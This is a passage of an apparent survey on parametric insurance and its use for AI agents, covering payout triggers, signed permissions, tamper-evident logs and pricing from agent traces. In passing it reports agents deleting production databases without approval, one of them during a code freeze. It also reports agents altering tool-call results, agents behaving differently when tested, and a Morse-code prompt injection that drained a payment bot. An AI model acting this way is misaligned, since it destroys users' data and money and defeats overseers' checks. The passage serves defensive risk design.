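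In May 2026 Jamaica bought a larger bond, of $200 million, with a modelled 3.86% chance of paying out each year (World Bank, *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica*, 2026). Its trigger looks easier to meet than the previous bond's, but a different firm did the modelling, so some of the difference may come from the model. Investors receive 6.75% a year, about 2.7 times the expected loss of 2.48%. Reti and Weil's proposed AI bond would pay them five to seven times the expected loss. Investors presumably charge less for hurricanes because they have far more data on them.

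### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after money arrived slowly during the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2017 it arranged $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries through bonds and swaps, which are private contracts with reinsurers. Donor governments paid the premiums. The facility was meant to pay out quickly, before an outbreak ran out of control, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020).

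The first serious test was another Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which had killed 2,169 people by the time GlobalCapital published *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*. The bonds paid nothing because they also required 20 deaths in a neighbouring country, and only a few people had died in Uganda, as the Center for Global Development points out. The facility also had a separate fund of donors' cash, which a committee could release at its discretion, and this provided $50 million in 2019. The fund served the same purpose as the gap insurance described earlier, but the committee decided the amount and nobody had to prove a loss.

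Covid-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists them:

- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank lending
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries

The last condition, on growth, caused the final delay. AIR Worldwide, which also did the calculations here, needed two weeks of World Health Organization data for each growth test and published the result three days later. On 9 April 2020 it found that growth had not been fast enough, although Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic bonds* put deaths worldwide at over 100,000. A week later it found that growth had met the test from 31 March. The swaps paid out $63.34 million on 24 April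 and the bonds $132.51 million on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. The last of the money reached the 64 recipient countries in September.

The total of about $196 million was also the most that could have been paid out for any coronavirus. It consisted of the whole $150 million class covering coronaviruses, Ebola and similar diseases, plus 16.67% of a $275 million class that otherwise covered influenza. More than half of the cover was therefore unavailable for Covid-19, however severe it became.

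The bonds paid recipients nearly twice the $107.2 million that donors spent on premiums. The money may also have come early for the poorest countries, which accounted for only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger was met. However, many of these countries could not test widely, so their reported cases understated the epidemic by an unknown amount. The Center for Global Development estimates that the cost of tackling Ebola rose about a hundredfold in roughly the time a payout took. A contract meant to stop outbreaks early shouldn't require 12 weeks to pass and hundreds of people to die before it pays. The World Bank did not renew the cover.

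### Kenyan herders and Florida insurers

Since 2010, herders in Marsabit, in northern Kenya, have been able to buy livestock insurance based on satellite images of vegetation. A formula turns the images into a predicted death rate for the animals in each district, and the policy pays for predicted losses above 15%. If the predicted rate is 40%, a herder receives 25% of the herd's insured value, regardless of how many of the herder's own animals died.

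Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2014), in *Basis Risk and the Welfare Gains from Index Insurance*, compared this index with livestock deaths in 736 households over eight half-year seasons. They first compared it with average losses in four districts in each season, making 32 comparisons. The index would have triggered a payment in eight cases where average losses were below 15%, and would have paid nothing in four cases where they were above 15%.

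Insurance removed about 63% of the severe risk that households shared with their neighbours, but *Index insurance quality and basis risk* (2016), the published version of the study, found that the average policyholder kept 69% of the original risk from severe losses. The measure squares losses beyond the 15% threshold, so the largest losses count most. Most of the remaining risk came from livestock deaths that affected one household but not its neighbours, and herd size, income and other household characteristics explained little of it.

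This was a favourable case for index insurance because drought was the largest single cause of livestock deaths and the designers had built the index from household records specifically to reduce basis risk. The sample also left out households that had no animals in one of the surveys, so it may understate the worst losses. Yet Jensen and colleagues' simulations suggest that most households would benefit from the insurance even at more than the commercial price, although it leaves most of their risk in place.

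Indices on hurricane losses worked much better for Florida's insurers in simulations. In a draft of the study mentioned earlier, Cummins and Lalonde simulated losses for 255 insurers covering 93% of the insured value of the state's homes. For one insurer with 92% of its business in two of the four regions, the statewide index reduced the variance of losses only 23% as much as a contract on the insurer's own losses would have, but the regional indices reduced it 97% as much. For an insurer whose business was spread across the state like the industry's, the figures were 91% for the statewide index and 96% for the regional indices.

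The main difference between the herder and the insurer is pooling. For an insurer with thousands of houses, losses from burst pipes and badly built roofs average out, and most of the remaining risk comes from storms, which the index measures. A herder has only one herd, so losses specific to that herd don't average out. A company with a handful of AI agents is in the herder's position, so an index of losses across many companies would probably suit an insurer of thousands of agents better than it would suit any of the companies.

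### Cloud outages and cyber catastrophes

Cloud-outage insurance is closer to insurance on AI agents, since both cover failures of software that one company runs for many others. Parametrix sells policies on outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The parties agree in advance which failures count, and according to Parametrix's *Cloud Outage Insurance*, the company's own monitoring system detects them. The seller therefore also measures the outages, whereas Jamaica and its investors relied on the National Hurricane Center.

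On 20 October 2025 Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia failed because of a fault in the system that translates service names into network addresses. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* estimates that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. According to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025), the first phase lasted 2 hours and 36 minutes and affected most customers in the region, while the second lasted 7.5 hours and was patchier. The second phase mainly hurt customers who needed to start new servers. A policy that paid after three hours of downtime, for example, would have paid only if the second phase counted as downtime.

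The outage triggered individual policies, and Artemis' *Parametrix pays claims swiftly after AWS outage triggers parametric policies* reported that Parametrix had paid claims. This shows that the trigger worked, but not that the payments matched customers' losses. Parametrix told Artemis that the same outage was too small to count as a catastrophic event for Cumulus, a cloud-outage catastrophe bond linked to the reinsurer Hannover Re (*Amazon AWS outage not a catastrophe for parametric cyber*, 2025). The results differ because the policies protect single companies from an outage, while the bond is for an event that produces far more claims at once.

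Some of this cover works like the double-trigger contracts described earlier. After a previous Microsoft outage of 2 hours and 24 minutes, Parametrix agreed to pay within weeks of customers confirming their losses, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cloud insurer Parametrix says claims 'triggered' after MS Azure outage*.

In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers, on customers' premises and elsewhere. A policy that paid only if a cloud provider had an outage would not have covered a business whose own machines had crashed, however long it was unable to work.

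Most cyber catastrophe bonds avoid this problem because they pay when an insurer's own claims from one event pass a high threshold, whatever the technical cause. Losses from the CrowdStrike outage were too small to trigger them, and no cyber catastrophe bond appears to have paid out. Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages* cites Parametrix's estimate of $540 million to $1.08 billion in insured losses from the outage, and an estimate of less than $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter.

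### Features of the better matches

Contracts with few conditions did better than those with many. Jamaica's bond depended on a storm's position and pressure, while the pandemic bonds required six conditions to hold at once. If six independent conditions each hold in 90% of the disasters a buyer cares about, all six hold in only 53% of them. The pandemic conditions were not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the problem, but each added condition can still leave a valid loss unpaid.

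A second source of money helped when the main contract's trigger was not met. CCRIF paid out after Hurricane Beryl, and the committee provided cash for Ebola. Both could help because they used a different test from the contract that had not paid, whereas a second contract with the same trigger would not have paid either.

The size of the first payment also mattered. Jamaica's payout jumps from nothing to $45 million when the pressure crosses a threshold. If payouts had started near zero at that threshold, Jamaica would still have received nothing for Beryl, but it would have missed out on much less money by falling 10 millibars short. Smaller index areas helped too. In Marsabit, the share of risk that an index could in principle cover more than doubled when Jensen and colleagues divided the region into its smallest localities. Even so, shared losses made up less than 15% of the total risk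 in five of the 16 localities, so no index could have helped much there.

### How AI agents differ from storms

These lessons about matching should also apply to AI agents. A trigger defined by one kind of failure will miss the others, just as a cloud-outage trigger would have missed the CrowdStrike outage.

Moral hazard is a bigger problem with agents than with hurricanes, because a company chooses its agent's model, permissions and instructions, whereas Jamaica can't change a hurricane's path. A dishonest company could even stage the event by having its agent delete a live volume that the company no longer needed. Requiring confirmation of a loss, as Parametrix did after the Microsoft outage, would make this harder.

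Contracts on weather and on AI agents also differ in who controls the evidence. Jamaica cannot alter the National Hurricane Center's readings, and a herder cannot alter a satellite image. But an agent's logs often sit on servers run by the insured company or its suppliers, and the company may be able to delete entries or rewrite the agent's permissions after the event. Pandemic cover fell between the two because it relied on government death counts.

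Cummins and Lalonde note that a large insurer could manipulate even an industry-wide index somewhat by over-reporting its losses, although the other insurers' figures would dilute the effect. An industry-wide index of agent failures would be protected in the same way, but it would leave a single company with most of its own risk, as the vegetation index did for the herders. A trigger based on the company's own agent would match its losses better but be easier to manipulate.

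Cloud-outage cover mostly avoids this trade-off because Parametrix can monitor Amazon's servers from outside, and a customer cannot make them fail. An outsider could also detect that an agent had deleted a database, but could not tell from the deletion alone whether it was a scope breach, as in the PocketOS case.

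## Designs for triggers that detect an agent leaving its authorised scope

Railway's servers recorded the PocketOS deletion, but Crane had not written down what he permitted the agent to do in a form that an outsider could check. A trigger for scope breaches needs a record of both the action and the permission.

### What a trigger needs

A trigger first needs a written scope. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for banks and similar firms. It lists how much the agent does without approval, where it works, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls apply to it. A test must be able to disprove every entry. For example, the list of permitted actions is false if the agent's credentials allow anything else. PocketOS would have failed that test months before the deletion, because the token allowed far more than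 adding and removing web domains.

The template also names the model version, tools and credentials, and sets an expiry date, since a new model or tool can make the old description wrong. Insurers should not copy its rule that a profile stops being valid once the agent leaves its scope. The rule makes sense for a certificate, but it would make a policy lapse at the moment of the breach.

A trigger needs rules that a program can apply. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) contrasts "never send money to account 183509" with "never send money to people I don't like". A contract can be settled without dispute only under the first rule.

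The trigger needs a record that neither the insured company nor the agent can alter. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR of one hacking incident. METR found that agents had changed what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. Someone independent of both sides of the contract then has to read the record and apply the rule.

The trigger should also be closely tied to the loss. An unauthorised request to read a table and an unauthorised deletion of that table are both scope breaches, but usually only the deletion costs much. A policy that paid a fixed amount for any breach would mostly pay for harmless ones.

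Manipulation takes many forms. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists five ways to game a contract that charges a company for each risky action its agent takes:

- split a large action into small ones
- spread the actions over several accounts or subsidiaries
- choose the agent's fallback action after seeing the charge
- insure one model and run another
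- use a model whose tool calls often fail before anything checks them

Chen's remedy for spreading is to add up all actions under common control. A company can also avoid charges when its agent's actions fail. In Chen's test runs, the model Kimi-K2.5 produced malformed actions about 36% of the time, and such a model would look safe in a log that recorded only completed actions. Chen proves that a company gains from these failures only if the charges it avoids exceed the value of the lost work plus the cost of the failure. A fee for each failed call, at least as large as the average charge, removes the gain.

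These tricks all reduce what a company pays. A company that would *receive* the payout has a motive to reach the threshold instead, and if the trigger adds up its agents' actions, routine deletions could help it do so. The count should therefore include only deletions that nobody approved.

Finally, the contract needs deadlines for reporting a breach and for handing over the evidence. The World Bank's pandemic bonds show the harm of waiting too long. But a company may also need time to notice that its agent has changed a few thousand records.

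### Four sources of evidence

| Source | What it records | What it misses | What it falsely flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway that checks tool calls | Calls outside the listed permissions | Misuse of a valid permission, and the effects of general-purpose commands | Actions that the user approved only in conversation |
| Third party, such as a bank or database host | Payments, deletions and other changes | Whether anybody permitted the change | Deliberate payments and deletions |
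| Evaluator or monitor | A judgement on whether the agent followed its instructions | Steps missing from the evidence, and convincing false accounts | Reasonable exceptions to a rule |
| Public incident index | Incidents that somebody reported | Incidents that companies kept private | Duplicate, exaggerated or mistaken reports |

A gateway is software that every tool call passes through. The best evidence on gateway triggers comes from Verifiable Agent Insurance, a system by Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues. The agent's supplier deposits money to back specific promises, such as that the agent will email only listed addresses. If a user complains, an independent verifier runs a program that compares the agent's log with the promise. If the promise was broken, the user receives a fixed sum whatever the loss, so this is an index contract.

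The system was tested on runs from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing agents. AgentDojo plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. The customer-service tasks in τ³-bench come with company policies, and ClawsBench simulates office work.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught from the original logs | Caught after adding records | False alarms after adding records |
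|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 93% | not tested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 38% | 38% | 5 of 51 |

The AgentDojo false alarms come from the original logs. Overall, the system detected violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, or 79.8% with the added records. These figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, where the program only has to compare a destination with a list. Many τ³-bench rules require the customer's confirmation, which the original logs recorded only as conversation text. When the researchers gave the agent a tool that recorded each approval, detection more than tripled.

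The false alarms often had a similar cause. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed in her address, but the program flagged the email because the address was not on its list.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary business than in these tests. The τ³-bench agents ran on small models that broke a rule in 84% of runs. If a company's agent broke a rule in 1% of sessions, and the trigger caught 80% of these but also fired in 7.4% of the other sessions, about nine payouts in ten would be for sessions in which the agent did nothing wrong. False alarms would then use up about 90% of the premium, compared with half in the earlier worked example, so a gateway trigger needs either much better records or proof of loss.

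A gateway also cannot determine what a general-purpose command will do. In July 2026, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol got a folder name wrong and deleted a user's home directory. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that their system could check whether the user had approved that exact command, but not which files it would delete.

A third party can supply evidence of what an agent did. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a contract called Recourse that ranks evidence by who signed it. Receipts from the database provider, or receipts that anyone can check using public data, allow automatic payment. Receipts from the agent's operator go to arbitration. The claimant's own account ranks lowest.

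In the database example, the system first tries to restore the deleted rows. It then pays up to $1,000 under a formula based on the number of rows still missing and the hours of downtime. This should match the loss better than a fixed sum, though the formula still needs a price per row. Recourse excludes leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, because nobody can agree in advance how to measure or limit them.

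In simulated database failures, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with permission checks and local recovery. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did equally well, so the reduction came from the rule and the money set aside to fund it, not from the blockchain. Uncompensated harm rose about fivefold when claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged the claims. In the tests with real database software, every receipt came from software that the operator controlled, so none would have qualified for automatic payment.

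Even a perfect receipt from the provider would leave open the question from the PocketOS case, which is whether anybody had permitted the deletion.

An evaluator, whether a person or another AI system, can weigh instructions that no program could check, but it can also be wrong. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues used the majority verdict of three language models to label the τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs, and in a sample of 60 it agreed with human reviewers on 51. That level of agreement is good enough for research but a poor basis for releasing $1 million. An agent may also behave better in tests run before the policy starts than it does at work, if it recognises that it is being tested.

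The AI Incident Database lists both the PocketOS and Replit deletions, which became public because the customers posted about them. A company that quietly restores its data or accepts a private settlement never appears in such an index. The number of listed incidents also rises when journalists take more interest in AI, even if agents fail no more often. Like the industry-wide indices described earlier, a public incident index would suit a large insurer better than a single company.

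### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) combines several of these pieces in the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source set of rules for handling money when someone hires an AI agent. In the paper's running example, the assistant of a user called Andy hires another agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars before a deadline.

1. The assistant offers a fee of $0.50, the other agent asks for $2.00, and they settle on $2.00. Both sides sign a hash of the agreement, a short code that would change if anybody altered the text.
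2. The assistant places the $2.00 fee in escrow, so neither side can take it before the job is finished.
3. An underwriter offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20, if the agent's supplier posts $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium and the supplier posts the collateral.
4. The system releases the $10 once the assistant has approved, along with either Andy or the underwriter.
5. The agent makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt. An evaluator compares it with the agreement.
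6. If the exchange passes, the supplier receives the fee and gets its collateral back. If it fails, Andy gets his fee back and can file a claim, and the supplier may lose its collateral.

Andy can refuse to pay the premium, and the supplier can refuse to post collateral. The job then goes ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk.

The claim pays the smaller of the loss and the limit. This is the earlier indemnity formula with no deductible and a 100% share, so the standard is capped indemnity with a structured trigger. Andy cannot profit from a failure, although he might with an index contract. His basis risk comes from wrong decisions by the evaluator and from losses above the limit, such as a penalty for paying a Canadian bill late.

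The prices in the example imply a reliable agent. If Andy loses the whole $10, the underwriter pays $9 after taking the collateral, so with a $0.20 premium it breaks even when about one job in 45 fails. At the 15% average failure rate assumed in Hua, Peng and colleagues' simulation, the fair premium with the same collateral would be $1.35.

### What the simulation found

The simulation runs 5,000 jobs. The amount at risk has a median of about $55, with a few much larger jobs. The underwriter estimates the chance of failure, *p*, and asks for collateral equal to a share *c* of the amount *M*. The share rises along an S-shaped curve as *p* rises. With a margin of λ, the premium is

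premium = *p* × (1 − *c*) × *M* × (1 + λ)

Each simulated user estimates the risk from 100 past jobs, with some added error, and buys cover if the expected loss looks larger than the premium. Suppliers post small amounts of collateral 90% of the time, but the full amount only 10% of the time. If a supplier refuses, half the users go ahead without cover.

With no margin and perfect risk estimates, 44.6% of jobs had cover, and users' losses fell by 61% compared with a market without underwriting. The underwriter lost $1,412. Since it charged a fair price for every job, this was presumably bad luck in a single run, but it shows why an underwriter needs a margin or a reserve. With a 10% margin, it made $3,419. With a 100% margin, only 12.6% of jobs had cover and users' losses fell by 24%.

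An underwriter that failed to recognise any risky job attracted the most simulated customers. When it also raised no false alarms, 82% of jobs had cover, but the underwriter lost $67,483.

The 61% reduction in users' losses does not account for the premiums they paid. By default, users also care only about average results, so they should buy cover only when the premium is less than the loss they expect. This can happen because they overestimate the risk, or because the supplier's collateral covers part of each claim, which lowers the premium. Part of the users' gain is therefore a cost to suppliers.

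Failures also fell by 12% to 23%, depending on the margin, because suppliers refused to post collateral for some risky jobs, which then did not go ahead. The results do not include the value of the cancelled jobs that would have succeeded.

The most important assumption for a trigger is that the simulation reveals the true outcome of every job, so the evaluator never makes a mistake. Hua, Peng and colleagues say the bottleneck is risk modelling, not settlement. That is fair for currency exchange, because a bank receipt shows most of what matters, but deciding whether a coding agent did what the user wanted may be as hard as estimating the risk.

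### Signed permissions and tamper-evident logs

The currency example works partly because Andy's agreement is precise. Several payment systems now produce similar records. As Hua, Peng and colleagues explain, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in signed documents called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a mandate for a particular shopping cart. If the user is absent, the agent relies on a broader mandate they have signed, which limits what it may buy. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent works similarly, but shows the shop and the payment network only the details each needs.

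A breach of a cart mandate is easy to detect, because the payment either matches the cart or doesn't. A broader mandate leaves more room for dispute. If a user authorises "running shoes under $150" and the agent buys a pair in the wrong size for $149, the purchase is within the mandate even though the shoes don't fit. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, warned firms about agents acting "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority". A signed mandate proves the actual scope, but it can prove the intended scope only if the user wrote it down.

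A mandate can also authorise two payments when the user meant one. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a proposed extension to Google's protocol that makes each mandate usable only once. It also lists a checkout standard from OpenAI and Stripe and a protocol from Visa that identifies agents to shops.

Outside payments, the equivalent is authenticated delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) defines it as giving an agent a task so that others can verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted the action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent. Today an agent often uses its owner's credentials, so the server's records can't show whether the owner or the agent sent a command.

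*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 survey, describes systems that go further by keeping credentials away from the agent. In one, a custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation the user approved. This design would have stopped the PocketOS agent from using the token it found, and it would give an insurer a clear record of every approval.

A log also has to be safe from later changes. Verifiable Agent Insurance does this with a chain of hashes. After each tool call, the software combines the new record with the previous hash to make the next one:

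new hash = *H*(previous hash, *H*(new record))

*H* is a function that turns any text into a short code, and changing an old record changes every code after it. The software signs each code and sends it to the user, so the supplier can't rewrite the log without creating a mismatch with the user's copies. A supplier might also run a command without recording it, so the software sends a signed notice before each call, and the call runs only after the user's computer has stored the notice.

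The delay is under 80 milliseconds per tool call, and storing periodic codes on a public blockchain costs less than one cent per session. But a hash chain protects only what the software recorded. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues assume that the supplier installed the recording software correctly and that the agent cannot change it.

The technology was working by late 2026 but was not yet standard in agents. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues had run 16 test claims on a live blockchain. Recourse ran on a test network and still lacked receipts signed by a provider. Many agents recorded the user's consent only in conversation.

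### Letting the developer define the payout

AI risk bonds resemble Reti and Weil's catastrophe bond, except that each developer writes its own definition of the event that triggers a payout. The argument for this design is that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might misbehave, so a standard list would soon be out of date. Investors would discourage poor definitions by demanding a higher yield from a developer whose trigger was vague, narrow or too lenient.

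The proposal's own model does not support the part about narrow triggers. An investor with $1 can earn a safe total return of *r*, or buy a bond that returns *R* if the event does not occur and nothing if it does. The investor is risk-averse, and *a* measures how strongly. If the event has probability π, the two choices are equally attractive when

(1 − π) × (1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*)

The equation includes the probability that the trigger fires, but not the harm that victims suffer when it doesn't. With *a* = 1 and a safe return of 4%, the required return is about 7.8% if the trigger fires in 2% of cases. If the developer narrows the definition until the trigger fires in 0.1% of cases, the required return falls to about 4.2%, although the AI system is just as dangerous as before.

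Investors would probably demand higher yields on bonds with vague triggers, because they wouldn't know how an arbitrator might read them, so developers would have a reason to avoid them. But developers could also get cheaper finance by making the triggers narrow. They would still have a bond to show their customers, and investors would collect their returns with little risk. People harmed by something just outside the definition would get nothing, and they have no say in the price.

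When Jamaica bought hurricane cover, it was protecting its own budget, so it wanted a trigger that would pay out. A developer has some of the same interest if it expects to lose lawsuits, because the bond would pay claims it would otherwise owe. If it expects to avoid liability, it has little reason to want a useful trigger.

Investors would also need to know how often the system fails and how the wording would apply to each failure. The proposal assumes that even the developer doesn't know the true probabilities, and relies on independent auditors to rate the developer's practices and the trigger. The auditors would rate more honestly if they were rotated and banned from selling advice to the same developer, but their ratings still wouldn't measure the probability of failure.

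A better check would be to test each proposed trigger against past incidents and publish the share of victims' losses it would have paid. A regulator or large customer could then require a minimum share. Morsink and colleagues recommend a similar approach for index insurance, and it would expose the narrow triggers that the market rewards through yields.

### Insurers with money at stake

*Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2025) leaves detecting misbehaviour to specialised insurers, which could themselves be AI agents. An insurer puts up a stake on behalf of a working agent, charges it a premium, and gets private access to its logs. A user who suffers a loss files a claim with a small bond. If the insurer rejects the claim, the user can escalate it. Both sides then post a further bond, and a verifier decides. The loser forfeits the bond and pays the verifier's fee.

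Insurers would specialise, with one testing the language model and another checking limits on payments, for example. A master insurer would then rely on their certificates when it put up the final stake. This design lets the insurer see the logs without the agent's owner having to publish them.

Hu and Chen prove that everyone behaves honestly in equilibrium if three conditions hold:

- 2*L* + *B* > *F*, so users escalate valid claims
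- the insurer's stake is at least *L*, so it can pay
- the agent's deposit plus the value of its future business exceeds its gain from misbehaving

*L* is the user's loss, *B* the bond and *F* the verifier's fee. The first condition seems to treat the loss as a gain. A user who wins recovers the loss and receives the insurer's bond, so if the user has to pay the fee, the condition should be *L* + *B* > *F*. For a small claim, such as a $50 loss with a $20 bond and a $100 fee, the published condition holds, but the user would be better off dropping the claim. If the loser always pays the fee, as the rules state, a user with a valid claim should always escalate.

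The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. Suppose it wrongly upholds a share *e* of false claims. A dishonest user then profits on average from escalating if

*e* > (*B* + *F*) / (*L* + 2*B* + *F*)

For a claimed loss of $10,000, a bond of $500 and a fee of $200 deter false claims only if the verifier wrongly upholds less than 6.25% of them. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues' program had a slightly higher false-alarm rate, 6.7%, on the original logs. At that rate, a bond of about $560 would be enough. If the verifier wrongly upheld 20% of false claims, the bond would have to be about $3,070, which many honest users could not afford.

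The third condition covers only misbehaviour that benefits someone. Nobody gained from the PocketOS deletion, so a modest deposit would have satisfied the condition and the agent would still have deleted the database. A stake can reduce accidents by giving the insurer a reason to inspect tokens and backups, but the model does not include this effect.

Stakes also require agents to have lasting identities, because an owner who can register a new agent for almost nothing can abandon one with a bad record. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied a public registry of agent identities that launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, and found that most of the identities never became active agents.

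### A sample clause for a database agent

The following clause, with invented figures, is for a company that lets an agent work on its live database. It combines the database host's record of what happened with a separate record of what the company approved.

1. Before cover starts, the company gives the verifier a signed list of the agent's credentials, its model and the protected tables.
2. The insurer pays if the host's records show that the agent's credentials deleted or overwrote at least 1,000 rows of protected tables within 24 hours, without a valid approval. Only tables that customers' requests had used in the previous 24 hours count.
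3. An approval is valid if an authorised person signed it before the operation and it names the table and the operation. If the company enters a freeze in the approval register, all approvals stop until an authorised person lifts it.
4. Operations that the host blocked do not count.
5. The source of the agent's instructions does not matter, unless the company or someone acting for it arranged the loss.
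6. The host and the keeper of the approval register must be independent of the company, and must send the verifier a hash of each new record within one minute.
7. If the company destroys or withholds records, the insurer pays nothing. If records are missing for any other reason, the company may prove the breach and its loss by other means.
8. The company must report the event within 14 days. The verifier decides within five working days of the report, and the insurer then advances $20,000. It later pays the rest of the proven loss, up to $200,000 in total, and the company returns any part of the advance that exceeds its loss.

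The advance gives the company money quickly, as PocketOS needed on its first Saturday, but the company cannot keep more than it lost. This is capped indemnity with a structured trigger, as in the Agentic Risk Standard.

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Replit's chief executive publicly promised a refund, but only as a gesture of goodwill. A trigger based on permissions would probably have missed this deletion, because the agent had the access to delete the database, and the freeze was only an instruction. The sample clause would pay if the deletion was large enough, because nobody had signed an approval for it, and the verifier wouldn't have to interpret the freeze.

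Because the clause is so simple, it would not trigger a payment if an agent broke the freeze by changing 200 rows or altering the program's code, even if the damage was serious. It could also pay for a deletion that an engineer requested in conversation without signing the register, and then regretted. If the agent's supplier also hosts the database, the host is not an independent witness when the customer's claim is against that supplier, so the contract would need another record keeper.

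A blocked attempt does not trigger the clause, which is right for a contract that repays losses. But an agent that tries 40 forbidden deletions in a week is a bad risk. The insurer could require the company to report blocked attempts and set the next premium based on them, although this would give the company a reason to stop recording them. An option on behaviour could pay out on attempts, since its holder need not have lost anything.

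Injected instructions are ones that an outsider hides in material the agent reads, such as a customer's email. The clause pays for a deletion they cause, because the payout depends on the deletion and the approval, not the agent's reasons. The same approach works for payments. In one 2026 case, an attacker hid a transfer instruction in Morse code, and a payment bot sent the attacker about $150,000 in cryptocurrency. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues note that a limit on amounts and recipients would have identified that breach whatever method the attacker used.

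They also let a user who deliberately tricks an agent collect the payout, on the grounds that the agent should have resisted. This may be a reasonable penalty for a supplier that promised its agent would resist. It would be a bad rule for a policy that pays the company running the agent, because an employee could plant the instruction that tricks it. The exclusion in the clause addresses this, but the insurer would have to prove who planted the instruction, and a careful fraudster would leave little evidence.

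A missing log is the hardest case, and the right rule depends on who holds the records. In Verifiable Agent Insurance, the supplier holds the log and pays the claim. The user wins if the supplier does not produce a matching log within three days, so the supplier has a reason to keep the log safe. Under the sample clause, the company receives the money, and the same rule would reward it for deleting evidence, so the clause pays nothing if the company destroyed the records.

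If the host lost the records by accident, neither side is at fault, and the company can try to prove its case from backups, invoices and its customers' complaints. This works like the gap insurance described earlier, and it would be slow. The hashes would help show which explanation is true. If the verifier holds a hash for a record the host can no longer produce, the record once existed and somebody lost or removed it. If the hashes stop an hour before the deletion, the insurer should ask who was able to turn off the recording.

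## Experiments that price cover from agent logs

An agent's log can help settle a claim, and an insurer could also use it to set the premium. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. They estimate a loss from the log and use the estimate to price cover and to decide when a person should check the agent's work.

### One customer, one task, one trace

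Xu and colleagues price each episode, which consists of one customer, one task and one trace (the recorded sequence of the agent's tool calls and messages). They argue that an insurer should not charge one price per product, because the same AI model can be harmless in a test environment and cause ruinous losses in a payments system. The customer's profile determines the value at risk. Average assets are $2,000 for a customer who mostly looks things up, $35,000 for a software company and $250,000 for a financial operation. The agent must also work in a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions.

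A program sorts each tool call into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting, and fixed rules then score it. For coding tasks the score is

action score = *I* × (0.35*B* + 0.25*U* + 0.15*T* + 0.25*A*)

where each letter is a number between 0 and 1:

- *I* is how hard the action is to reverse
- *B* is how much it could affect
- *U* is how uncertain the agent is
- *T* reflects when in the task it happens
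- *A* is how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the loss

Irreversibility (*I*) multiplies everything else in the score. Reading a file has an *I* of 0, so the action scores 0 however many files the agent reads. *I* is 0.1 for editing a file with a saved history, 0.8 for sending an email, and 1 for permanent deletion.

The gate makes sense for deletions but not for privacy. An agent that opens thousands of medical records changes nothing, yet its owner may face a large claim. Xu and colleagues compared their loss categories with 10,037 public cyber incidents and matched 93% of the incidents to the exposure of private data or secrets. Those incidents are a poor guide to how often agents will leak data, but they show that unauthorized reading of data can be expensive.

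The next step combines the action scores into a trace score, *R*, and converts it into a chance of failure, *p*:

*R* = 0.6 × (average action score) + 0.4 × (average of the highest-scoring 20% of actions)

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6*R*))

The expected claim uses the indemnity formula given earlier, with the same deductible *D*, limit *M* and insurer's share *q*:

expected claim = *p* × *v* × *q* × average of min{ max(*S* − *D*, 0), *M* }

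*S* is the size of the loss if the agent fails, and *v* is a discount for weak evidence that the agent caused it. Finally,

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × CVaR95

CVaR95 is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The ordinary loading, θ, is 5% in the portfolio simulations. The tail loading, λ, sets how much the insurer charges for the capital it needs to survive very bad outcomes.

### The price of one database migration

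In the paper's worked example, a coding agent fixes the way a program reads dates and then runs a migration, which rewrites records in a live database. The trace has ten actions. Six reads, a test run and a final check all score 0. The edit to the program scores 0.081. The migration, which the agent runs without a rehearsal, scores

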